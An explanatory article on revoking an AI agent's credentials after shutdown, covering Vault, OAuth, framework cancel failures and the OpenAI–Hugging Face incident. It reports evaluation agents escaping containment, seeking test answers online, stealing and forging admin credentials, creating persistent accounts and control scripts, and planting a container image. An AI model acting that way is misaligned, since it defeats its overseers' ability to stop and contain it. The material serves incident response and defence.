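# Revoking Credentials When a Compromised AI System Is Shut Down

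## What credentials does a running AI agent hold?

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it call tools and act on other systems. It may read a mailbox, query a database, push code to a repository or start a payment. The agent runs in a process, which can be an ordinary program, a scheduled job or a container (a program packaged with its own files and isolated from the rest of the machine). Outside systems cannot inspect that process. They receive a request over the network along with a credential, which is data that proves to the receiving system that its holder may act. API keys, login tokens, certificates and signing keys are all credentials.

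An agent counts as compromised if an attacker has taken it over, or if it has exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved. The people responding have to stop the agent's process and revoke its credentials, which means making them unacceptable before their normal expiry. Stopping the process does not revoke the credentials, because a credential is data and a copy on another machine works as well as the original.

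### How the agent comes to hold them

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that an agent is client software like any other to the services it uses. The service has to establish which client is calling and on whose behalf. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which the agent calls a tool server, which then calls the actual service, such as Salesforce or GitHub. South notes that developers often rely on custom solutions for the second call. One tool call can therefore use two credentials, one in the agent's process and one in the tool server, and a responder who lists only the credentials in the agent's container will miss the tool server's.

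An agent running on a developer's machine usually inherits the credentials already stored there. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists SSH keys (for logging in to remote machines), GitHub personal access tokens, cloud command-line profiles and tokens for publishing software packages. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the web standard for granting software limited access to an account. These figures describe published code, and deployed agents may well differ. Static keys often have no expiry date, in which case a stolen copy keeps working until someone revokes the key.

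Copying these credentials is often easy. Many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). That is reasonable while only the developer's own code runs in the container, but an agent that can run shell commands can print every variable with a single command. NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that it found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and shell history. The testers could often collect an agent's credentials and use them elsewhere. Where network controls blocked outgoing traffic, they got agents to type the secrets into the chat window.

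Ordinary debugging leaks credentials too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) found credential leakage in 520 of the 17,022 agent skills it examined, or 3.1%. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. Print and logging statements accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerabilities. Agent frameworks feed printed output back into the model's context, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to extract the credential.

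### Issuer, holder and verifier

*Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), from the web standards consortium W3C, uses a university degree to explain the roles around a credential. The university issues the degree, the graduate holds it, and an employer verifies it before hiring. For an agent's credentials, the issuer is the system that creates a credential and can declare it invalid. The holder is whoever possesses it, and the verifier is the system that decides, at the moment of use, whether to accept it. In OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token, the client software presents it, and a resource server, such as a mailbox, validates it. With a plain API key, the same company, such as a model provider, usually both issues and verifies the key.

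Different parties may have the power to cancel a credential and to refuse it. For example, a university can annul a degree, but an employer who looks only at the paper diploma will still accept it. Someone the issuer did not intend may also hold the credential.

### Bearer credentials and proof of a private key

A bearer credential, such as a static API key, works for anyone who holds a copy of it. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that any party in possession can use in the same way, without proving control of a cryptographic key. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

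Other credentials require the holder to prove that it has a private key. The holder signs fresh data with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against the matching public key, so the private key is never sent. In mutual TLS (mTLS), for example, both ends of an encrypted connection authenticate, and the client does so with its certificate and private key. An issuer can protect OAuth tokens the same way by tying each one to a key, so that a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

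This protection is less effective once the agent itself is compromised. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, warns in its OAuth security guidance that the protection fails when an attacker obtains both the token and the key, for example through corrupted client software. If the agent's process can read the private key from a file, so can whoever controls the process, and anyone who copies a certificate together with its key can use them elsewhere, as they could a password. Keeping the key in a separate hardware or software module can prevent it from being copied out. An intruder can still use the key through the module, but only while they have access to the module.

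### Checking with the issuer, or checking alone

Verifiers also differ in whether they consult the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. A token can be a reference that the verifier must look up with the issuer every time a client presents it, so the next lookup fails once the issuer has cancelled the token. A token can also be self-contained, carrying its permissions and expiry date, typically under the issuer's signature. The verifier can then check it without contacting anyone, which avoids a network call but leaves the issuer with no built-in way to revoke the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revoking self-contained tokens as extremely hard or even impossible.

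Much of practice lies somewhere between. In Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, the verifier asks the issuer whether a token is still active, but it may store the answer and reuse it for a while, at the price of acting on stale information. Verifiers of certificates may download a list of revoked certificates at intervals. A simple bound covers all these arrangements. Suppose a credential has *L* minutes of life left when the issuer revokes it, and the verifier goes at most *c* minutes without fresh information. A copy can then pass new checks for at most

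min(*L*, *c*) minutes

after the revocation. With a lookup at every use, *c* is close to zero. For a verifier that never asks, *c* has no limit and only *L* counts. Hence the suggestion in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* to give tokens a life of about five minutes and make agents renew them constantly: after revocation the renewal fails, though every renewal adds some delay to normal work.

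The bound has two gaps. A connection that the verifier has already accepted may stay open beyond it. And if the issuer runs many servers, they do not all learn of a revocation at once. Lodderstedt and colleagues call for immediate invalidation but concede that this delay occurs in practice.

### Expiry, revocation, disablement and rotation

Expiry is the end date the issuer sets in advance. It takes effect without anyone acting, but many static keys have no expiry date.

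Revocation ends a credential's validity before its planned expiry. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *key revocation* as a notice to affected parties that a key should leave operational use before its planned period is over. For certificates, its *revocation* entry describes permanently ending the binding between the certificate and an identity. A notice helps contain a compromised agent only once the verifier refuses the credential. For example, if an issuer publishes a notice at noon, a verifier that refreshes its information every half hour may not act on it until 12:20.

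The issuer marks a disabled credential as unusable but, unlike a revoked one, can later restore it. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking each agent identity through the states registered, active, suspended and retired, partly so that nobody confuses revoking an identity with deleting its records, which investigators will want. While it lasts, disablement contains a copied credential as effectively as revocation does, which makes it attractive when responders suspect a compromise but cannot yet prove one. The risk is that a colleague whose service has broken switches the credential back on.

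Deleting a secret from the place where it leaked does not revoke it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials developers had removed from 107 code repositories were still present across more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository. A verifier does not check the repository, so the leaked credentials keep working unless someone revokes them at the issuer.

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, and it may or may not include revoking the old one. Administrators often leave both valid for a time so that no service breaks during the changeover. Issuing a replacement does not stop verifiers from accepting the old credential, so anyone with a copy can keep using it until it is revoked. Rotation without revocation therefore does not contain the compromise. If the compromised agent is still running and receives the replacement, the intruder may get that as well.

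NHIMG, an industry site on machine identities, calls treating rotation as revocation the most common misapplication of the term. A trade glossary is weak evidence for that ranking, but the error is easy to make because the job looks finished once the configuration shows a new key. For a leaked cloud key, the same glossary gives a better approach, disabling the key at once and replacing it only after every dependent system has stopped trusting it. Live automation may break in the meantime.

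### Credentials that create other credentials

An issuing credential is one that can create further credentials, and a derived credential is one obtained by using another. In OAuth, the standard pair is a longer-lived refresh token, used only to obtain new access tokens, and a short-lived access token, used to make the actual requests. The sample server response in Jones and Hardt contains both, and its access token lasts 3,600 seconds.

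Revoking a credential does not always revoke the credentials issued from it. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that if an issuer does not support revoking access tokens, those tokens stay valid after the refresh token is revoked. If such an issuer revokes the refresh token ten minutes after issuing the 3,600-second access token from the sample, up to 50 minutes of access remain. An inventory of an agent's credentials therefore has to include any that each credential could have produced, not only those on disk when responders look.

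### An example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical agent processes supplier invoices for a company. It runs in a container, sends the text of each invoice to a hosted language model to extract the amounts, and enters the result in the accounting system. Before anyone noticed a problem, its credentials, including private keys, ended up on a machine outside the company. The company does not know whether an attacker copied them or the agent sent them out itself while exceeding its instructions, or how many copies exist.

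The agent holds four credentials. Its secret ID is the password-like half of its login to a secrets manager, a server that stores secrets and releases them to authorised programs. The term comes from AppRole, a login method in the secrets manager HashiCorp Vault. Its LLM API key lets it call the hosted model, with usage billed to the company's account. It also has an mTLS certificate and access to a signing key, a private key used to sign tokens so that verifiers will accept them.

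| Credential | Use by the invoice agent | Who verifies, and how | Assumed numbers (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ID | Logs in to the secrets manager and receives a login token | The secrets manager, against its own records | Assumption: the secret ID has no expiry; each login token lasts 60 minutes |
| LLM API key | Calls the hosted language model | The model provider, against its own records | Assumption: no expiry; the key stops working within 1 minute after someone disables it |
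| mTLS certificate and its private key | Opens connections to the accounting system | The accounting system, against a downloaded revocation list | Assumption: 24 hours left before expiry; the list refreshes every 30 minutes; a connection may last 60 minutes |
| Token-signing key | Signs tokens for the company's payment services | The payment services, alone, with a stored copy of the key's public half | Assumption: the services keep that copy for 15 minutes before fetching it again |

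Every number in the table is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not a measurement or a vendor's default. A real team would have to use its own numbers.

The secret ID and the signing key are both issuing credentials, but only the signing key lets someone with a copy create tokens without contacting the secrets manager. Someone with the secret ID must request each new login token from the secrets manager, so the company can refuse the request and may see it in a log. A person who has the signing key can produce tokens on any computer, in any name and with any expiry date that the payment services will accept, and the company has no list of tokens to cancel.

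## Why does stopping the process leave its access intact?

Suppose the company in the invoice example kills the agent's container at 14:00 and does nothing else. At 14:05, someone on the outside machine connects to the accounting system with the copied certificate and private key. The accounting system checks the certificate's signature and expiry date, and looks for it on the downloaded revocation list. The certificate passes all three checks. The connection request contains no reference to the container, so the accounting system accepts it as it would have before the shutdown.

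Credentials are designed to let a service decide on a request without knowing anything about the program that sent it. Stopping the process does not revoke them, so the limit of min(*L*, *c*) minutes, which counts from revocation, does not begin. All four copied credentials remain valid for as long as they would have otherwise.

Killing the container is still worth doing because it stops the agent from making further decisions there and closes any network connections its process held. But it doesn't remove anything that the agent, or whoever controlled it, had already placed somewhere else.

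### How access outlives the process

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise an agent's authority, including child processes, delegated credentials, sessions, queue records, timers and reservations. An incident in July 2026 provides real examples of several carriers. OpenAI's agents got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident that August in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

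The simplest way for access to survive a shutdown is for another process to have a copy of the credential. During the incident, agents posted a credential from Hugging Face's production servers on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI reports that another agent, running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Stopping the agent that first obtained the credential would not have prevented this.

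Programs that the agent starts, called child processes, normally inherit its environment variables, including any API keys stored there. On Linux, a child process does not automatically stop when its parent does. Killing the whole container ends the child processes inside it, but an agent may have started programs on other machines. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents left a control script that fetched new commands every five seconds. The script would have kept running after the agent that installed it was stopped, and other agents could have kept sending it commands.

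Queued and scheduled jobs are harder to stop because the service may have already checked the agent's authority before anyone responds. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. A remote worker still picks up the message and completes the reservation. Deleting the worker would be a poor remedy because it may also be doing legitimate work for someone else.

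The invoice agent could cause the same problem by scheduling a payment. If it submits a payment at 13:50 for execution at 02:00 the next day, the payment service may check the token only at submission. In that case, killing the container at 14:00 and withdrawing the signing key at 14:01 would not stop the payment, and someone would have to find the order and cancel it.

An account that the agent created has its own password or tokens, so it does not depend on the credential that the agent used to create it. A machine that the agent enrolled in a network can also keep its access, because revoking an enrolment key does not necessarily disconnect machines that have already joined. OpenAI's agents used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's VPN, the private network through which staff reach internal systems.

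Login sessions can also outlast the process. A session is usually a record on the server plus a token on the client, and it has to survive a dropped connection so that users don't need to log in again after every network fault. In the invoice example, a login token that the secrets manager issues at 13:59 works until 14:59 whether or not the container still exists. Any tool server that the agent used also stays connected to the service behind it.

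Finally, the agent itself may come back. Many companies run containers under an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes, which keeps a set number of them running. When a container is killed, the orchestrator treats it as a crash and starts a replacement with the credentials listed in its configuration. If a malicious invoice caused the compromise and is still in the mailbox, the new agent will read it too. Responders therefore have to set the number of copies to zero as well as kill the one they can see.

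A restart can also run code planted by the compromised system instead of the original software. OpenAI found that agents had cached their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so a container started under that name would have run the agents' code. It found no evidence that any workload ran that code.

### What a framework's cancel function stops

Agent software usually has its own cancel function, which responders may use instead of killing the process because it is quicker to reach and less disruptive. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how well these functions work in six open-source agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents.

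Each test is a small program with no language model. A tool performs one action, represented by a new line in a log, while the test cancels the run or lets a deadline pass. Khan defined a violation in advance as an action that happens after the caller learns that the run has stopped. Every verdict was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, tool in asynchronous code | Deadline passes |
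|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late action | No late action | Late action |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action | No result | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action | No late action | Late action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late action | No late action | No late action, or the framework refuses the setup |
| CrewAI | Late action | No result | Caller waits past the deadline, and the action happens |
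| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Late action | Late action |

A worker thread is a separate line of execution inside the same program. Frameworks run a tool in one when the tool has to wait, for example for a payment service to reply, and they cannot interrupt it. In all five Python frameworks, the caller saw the cancellation, but the thread kept running and the action happened. Asynchronous code hands back control at set points, where Python can stop it, and it did stop in the three frameworks that had a result for this case. In JavaScript, asynchronous code kept running. Whether cancellation works therefore depends on how the developer wrote the tool, which a responder is unlikely to know during an incident.

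Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running jobs that developers often recommend for reliability. A job that regularly reported back to the engine received the cancellation and took no further action. The same job without those reports completed its action after the cancellation was visible to the caller.

Khan ranks late actions below the other failures in the study because each involves a single action already in progress. That ranking is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a compromised agent's one action may be to create a new API key or administrator account, and the access that survives then allows much more than one action.

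The study's largest numbers are for a different control, the pause for human approval. When an agent proposed several actions at once and one needed approval, every framework with such a pause could carry out the others while it waited for a decision. In live tests on LangGraph, an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Out of 300 runs per model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

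Khan chose the three tasks in those runs because they were likely to trigger the fault. On an independent customer-service benchmark, the two models tested mostly performed consequential actions one at a time, so 215 in 1,200 should not be taken as the rate in ordinary use. Newer models may also behave differently. The cancellation results do not involve a model, so they will change only when the frameworks change.

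Bug reports provide some evidence that cancellation fails outside the laboratory. Khan collected 13 public reports of stop controls failing, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when cancelled, and in the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. Such reports cannot establish how often cancellation fails, particularly because users may never notice that a cancelled action went ahead.

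Killing the operating-system process is more reliable than the cancel function because it also ends the worker threads. But it cannot recall a request that has already left the machine, and it can prevent the software from finishing its cleanup. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around an agent's model, describes an engine that stops correctly but then crashes on exit and never runs its session-end hooks, the code meant to run as a session closes. If a team relied on such a hook to revoke credentials, the credentials would remain valid. Revocation should run from a separate system that keeps working when the agent's process dies.

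The same guide lists what a stop should do inside the software: prevent new tool calls and model requests, close open approval requests, and stop any helper agents. Its tests cover all of these, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause is unknown.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gateway server between an agent and its tools that checks each call. The agent must request permission for every action and identify the run that action belongs to. Once an operator cancels the run, SoundGate refuses all its later requests, including those from a thread that is still running. In effect, SoundGate is a verifier with access to the run's cancellation status, which the accounting system lacked at 14:05. With SoundGate in place, the late actions no longer occurred in any of the six frameworks.

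The protection covers only actions that pass through the gateway. Khan shows how to use operating-system controls to block an agent's tools from going around it. Those controls don't stop an outsider with a copied API key from calling the service directly from another machine. To prevent that, the service itself has to refuse the key.

### Cancelling a task on another system

When an agent has handed work to another server, cancelling that work means sending the server a message. An agent can hand off work through MCP, which connects agents to tools and supports long-running tasks, or through A2A (Agent2Agent), which lets one agent delegate a task to another.

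Neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that the work has stopped after a task is cancelled. Zhu and Wang read the MCP specification as treating cancellation as a change to the task's recorded state that takes effect eventually, and the A2A specification as calling for an attempt to cancel. They consider this unavoidable because the remote work may already be impossible to undo, so a protocol that guaranteed cancellation would sometimes be wrong.

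How much can remain after a task is cancelled depends on how far it had got. A server can discard a task it has not yet accepted. An accepted task may have an entry in a queue that survives restarts, and a running task may have passed credentials to helpers. If the task is about to finish, its final action may happen before the cancellation takes effect. A responder cannot tell from the status "cancelled" which of these cases applied, so Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol treats the acknowledgement as one piece of evidence among several.

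In a small test suite, an action already scheduled still went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. The tests used no real provider, so they show that this failure can happen but not how often.

### Why revocation without termination also fails

Revoking the credentials without stopping the process can also leave the agent with access. Suppose the company revokes all four of the invoice agent's credentials at 14:00 while the container keeps running. The accounting system checked the certificate when the agent connected, and in the example it lets a connection last 60 minutes. An agent that connected at 13:55 can keep entering invoices until 14:55. Killing the container would have closed that connection immediately.

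The company still has invoices to process, so someone will issue new credentials to restore the service. If these go to the container that is still running, the intruder who controls it will have replacements for the four revoked credentials within seconds.

A running agent can also find credentials that nobody issued to it. OpenAI reports that on 10 July one of its agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. OpenAI could not have revoked them in advance, because they belonged to other people. No attacker was directing the agent, which had a task to complete and could use other people's credentials to get further with it.

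### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers online instead of solving the tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The account below is OpenAI's own, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

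On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to the test machines. Within about 20 minutes, they had created two accounts with administrator rights. Either account would have kept working after the agent that created it was stopped. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required. The agents kept using the server until it failed late on 4 July.

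On 5 July, responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised account and code that the agents had installed. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared login that the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents again reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. On 9 July they obtained new access tokens valid for a year, but their later attempts to become administrators failed.

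The revocation of 5 July seems to have worked on the credentials it covered, since OpenAI describes no later use of them. But when the agents were run again, they had the same kind of tasks and a server with other weaknesses, and they soon found another way out. The research model had also trained while agents were using the server to reach the internet, and revoking a credential does not remove what a model has learned. This is not a clean case of revocation without termination, because evaluations that "resumed" must have stopped first. It still shows that containment can be brief if the agents return before anyone understands what they were doing.

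On 13 July, agents took the key Artifactory used to sign its login tokens. They used it to forge an administrator token, which the server accepted, and half an hour later they were using that token to list the server's users and permissions. OpenAI did not detect the theft at the time, so nobody revoked the key.

Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with code for forging tokens. The new agents were in a separate evaluation run and needed nothing from the original processes. They created a new administrator token, which the server also accepted. OpenAI observes that agents able to generate new administrator credentials did not need to keep a program running on the server.

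The agents stole the signing key on 13 July, eight days after the 5 July revocation, so the theft does not count as a failure of that revocation. The relevant failure is that the stolen key remained valid until 19 July. Stopping every agent involved in the theft would not have changed that. Withdrawing a signing key is a separate operation with its own complications, which a later section covers.

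On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders have to assume that an agent may have copied any secret it read, so the list of credentials to revoke grew by hundreds before the shutdown began.

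An agent had created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted it at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. OpenAI's timeline lists no use of the account in that interval, but it remained available to anyone who had its password or token.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of containers in Kubernetes) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the models. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. Ending an evaluation run does not remove any of these. OpenAI then blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment. Removing the server that checks tokens can contain a stolen signing key, because forged tokens are useless without a server to accept them, provided the company can manage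 without the service.

Shutting down a system requires an inventory of what is running, just as revoking its access requires an inventory of its credentials. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July, the company shut down one more, a low-traffic version it had missed. OpenAI says it is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

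### What Hugging Face could do

Hugging Face could not stop the agents because they were running on other companies' machines. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. The disclosure described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, so shutting down any one of them would have achieved little.

It could still remove the agents from its own systems. It closed the weaknesses that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and rotated the credentials it knew to be affected. It then began a wider rotation of secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. Rebuilding the machines mattered because if a server had still been running the control script, the agents could have obtained its new credentials at the next five-second check.

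Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, in a technical account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages about 160 actions an hour across all the agents, counting only those the company could recover. At that rate, the agents could take about 80 actions during the 30-minute refresh interval assumed for the invoice company's revocation list.

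MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* summarises the forensic account as saying that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. This is to be expected when defenders can revoke credentials but cannot stop the agent. However, this is a magazine's summary, and OpenAI's timeline does not show how often this happened because it does not record Hugging Face's individual revocations.

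The two companies connected their investigations through the stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face so they could be replaced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that Hugging Face said the credentials were already revoked. OpenAI reports only that Hugging Face confirmed it had already rotated two of them.

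The two rotated credentials may not be the whole set, and rotation can leave the old credential working. Hugging Face's disclosure says that it both revoked and rotated the affected credentials, so those it had identified by 16 July probably no longer work. For any others in OpenAI's files, someone would have had to go through the list and find out whether each one still worked.

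## How are secret IDs, tokens and LLM API keys revoked?

Verifiers check the invoice agent's secret ID and LLM API key against the issuer's records at every use. They check most login tokens and many cloud credentials the same way. Changing a credential's record revokes it, but any credentials it was used to obtain have their own records, and a large provider's servers do not all update at once.

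### Logging in to Vault with a secret ID

The invoice agent's AppRole login to HashiCorp Vault has four steps:

1. An administrator creates a role for the agent and sets which secrets it may read and how long its login tokens last. Vault assigns the role an identifier, the role ID.
2. Vault generates a secret ID for the role. It also returns an accessor, a reference with which an administrator can look up or destroy the secret ID without knowing its value.
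3. The agent sends the role ID and the secret ID to Vault and receives a login token, which has an accessor of its own.
4. The agent presents the token with every later request. It does not need the secret ID again until the token runs out.

HashiCorp's *Best practices for AppRole authentication* compares the role ID to a username. The role ID is not confidential, and developers may build it into a container image, so responders gain little by changing it. They have to destroy the secret ID, which never expires and can be used any number of times unless an administrator sets limits.

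Responders can destroy a secret ID with one command. HashiCorp's *AppRole auth method (API)* gives two versions of it, one that uses the secret ID itself and one that uses its accessor. The accessor is useful in an incident because the only copy of the secret ID the company knows about may be inside the compromised container. A role can have several secret IDs at once, so responders who don't know which one leaked can have Vault list all the accessors and use them to destroy every secret ID.

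### Tokens that outlast the secret ID

Once Vault destroys the secret ID, nobody can use it to log in. Login tokens that Vault has already issued continue to work. HashiCorp does not state this in its instructions for destroying a secret ID, but it follows from how Vault links tokens to one another.

Vault arranges tokens in a tree. A token created with another token becomes its child, and revoking a token also revokes all its descendants. HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that without this rule, a user could escape revocation by generating an endless supply of child tokens. A secret ID is not a token, so it isn't in the tree, and a token from an AppRole login is an "orphan", meaning it has no parent. Destroying the secret ID therefore does not revoke the login token or its children.

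In a Vault mailing list thread started by Roy (2016), *how to renew AppRole secret-id?*, a user reported in 2019 that tokens were still valid after the secret ID was gone. Michel Vocks replied that this was expected, comparing it to changing a user's password, which nobody expects to cancel that user's existing tokens. Deleting the whole role also leaves existing tokens valid, according to Christophe T.D. (2017), in *Revoking tokens issued by a compromised AppRole*. These exchanges are several years old, but HashiCorp's documentation still describes login tokens as orphans.

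How long a token can outlast its secret ID depends on settings that an administrator chose before the incident. A renewable token expires after a set time unless its holder renews it, and renewals can extend it only up to a maximum lifetime. Renewal requires only the token, so an intruder who holds it can renew it after the secret ID is gone. The cloud provider STACKIT describes fairly short limits for its Vault-style service in *Session and token handling*, while Vault's default maximum is 32 days.

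| Token settings | Expires without renewal | Latest expiry with renewal |
|---|---|---|
| STACKIT's service | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Example in HashiCorp's best practices | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| HashiCorp's example of a batch token | 10 minutes | Not renewable |
| Vault's default maximum | Up to 32 days | 32 days |
| Periodic token | After the chosen period | No limit, unless an administrator sets one |

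The invoice agent's login token expires after the assumed 60 minutes only if nobody can renew it. The login that Christophe T.D. posted shows a token that lasts 768 hours, the full 32 days, without renewal.

Batch tokens, in the third row, are encrypted data that Vault does not store. Vault can issue them in large numbers with little overhead, and HashiCorp recommends them for machines. However, administrators cannot revoke them by hand, and they have no accessors. If the invoice agent used the ten-minute batch token in HashiCorp's example, responders would destroy the secret ID and then wait up to ten minutes for the token to expire. That is better than overlooking a 32-day token, but an agent can still do a lot of damage in that time.

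### Finding and revoking the login tokens

Someone who can identify an ordinary Vault token, called a service token, can revoke it at any time. In the manual method Christophe T.D. describes, an administrator lists the accessors of all current tokens, looks up each one, and revokes the tokens whose metadata contains the compromised role's name. Christophe T.D. considered this error-prone and unworkable at scale. A script can do the searching, but it should run after the secret ID is destroyed. Otherwise, an intruder can log in again while the script is running.

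Responders in a hurry can instead revoke tokens by login path. Vault records the path through which each token was created, and one command revokes all tokens from a given path along with their descendants. HashiCorp's *Token authentication* calls this a "break glass" procedure for a suspected compromise. All roles in one AppRole installation share a path, so revoking its tokens would log out the invoice agent and every other application that uses the path.

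Administrators can enable AppRole at more than one path in Vault, so a company could give a high-risk agent its own path. Responders could then revoke everything the agent had obtained by logging in, without affecting anyone else. Administrators would have to set this up before the incident.

A program that starts jobs can also keep track of their tokens. HashiCorp gives the example of Nomad, a scheduler that can store each token's accessor with the ID of the job that received it. When the job ends, the scheduler uses the accessor to revoke the token without having to search for it.

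A compromised agent with enough permissions could create orphan tokens, which are outside the tree and survive the revocation of the token that created them. Vault also has a command that revokes a single token and turns its children into orphans. HashiCorp advises caution with this command, and a responder who used it by mistake would leave the child tokens valid.

### Credentials that Vault created or stored

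The login token is only a means of getting other secrets, and what happens to those depends on where they came from.

HashiCorp's Vault can create some credentials on demand, such as an AWS access key for one program, and it attaches a lease to each. The lease records how long the credential should last and how to cancel it. When an administrator revokes a login token, Vault revokes every lease obtained with that token. If the lease is for an AWS access key, Vault deletes the key from AWS, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*. Administrators who suspect that a whole system has been breached can also revoke all leases of one kind, such as those for every AWS key that Vault has issued.

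Vault's key-value store holds other secrets that were created elsewhere and copied in, and Vault issues no leases for them. If the invoice agent's LLM API key is in that store, revoking the login token prevents the agent from reading the key again but does not cancel the key. Someone still has to disable it at the model provider.

Even leased credentials may not be revoked by the time the command finishes, because Vault by default queues revocations and carries them out in the background. In a HashiCorp tutorial, the success message reads "All revocation operations queued successfully!", which a responder could easily take to mean that the work is done. HashiCorp's *lease revoke* describes an option that makes the command wait for completion.

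The same page describes a force option, which deletes Vault's record of a lease even if Vault failed to cancel the credential on the target system. HashiCorp intends it for cases where someone has already removed the credential by hand. If a responder uses it to clear an error message, a database password could keep working with no record of it in Vault.

Vault can also sign identity tokens that other systems check without contacting Vault. On HashiCorp's forum, Julian reported that one of these tokens was still valid after the Vault token used to create it had been revoked.

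### Revoking OAuth tokens

RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt et al.) defines a standard procedure for revoking OAuth tokens. The client software sends the token to a dedicated address at the authorization server and proves its identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that client, then invalidates it.

Responders have to revoke the refresh token as well as the access token, because the holder can use the refresh token to get a new access token. RFC 7009 permits a server to revoke the refresh token when it revokes the access token, but does not require it. When a server revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke the access tokens based on the same authorization grant, if it supports revoking access tokens.

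Responders should revoke the refresh token before the access token. Suppose a responder revokes an access token at 14:00:00 and the refresh token at 14:00:30. At 14:00:10, an intruder exchanges the refresh token for a new access token that lasts an hour. Unless the server cancels the new access token along with the refresh token, the intruder keeps access until 15:00:10, even though the responder revoked both original tokens.

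A server can also report success while an intruder still has a working token. Under RFC 7009, the server gives the same reply whether it has just revoked a token or the token was already invalid. Many servers replace the refresh token each time a client uses it, so if an intruder has used the stolen token, the responder's copy may be out of date and the intruder's newer one may still work. Cancelling the whole grant through the service's administration page is safer, if the service offers that.

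Responders can also use the administration page when they don't have the tokens. Revoking a token through RFC 7009 requires its value, which may exist only in the agent's memory and on an intruder's computer.

### GitHub's revocation by token type

GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes controls, introduced in August 2026, that let administrators act on one type of credential, such as personal access tokens, SSH keys, OAuth app tokens or the user tokens of GitHub Apps. Until then, GitHub's emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now, for example, delete all of a company-managed user's personal access tokens and leave that user's SSH keys alone. Organisation and enterprise administrators have the same controls, through the website or the API. GitHub logs each action and emails the affected users.

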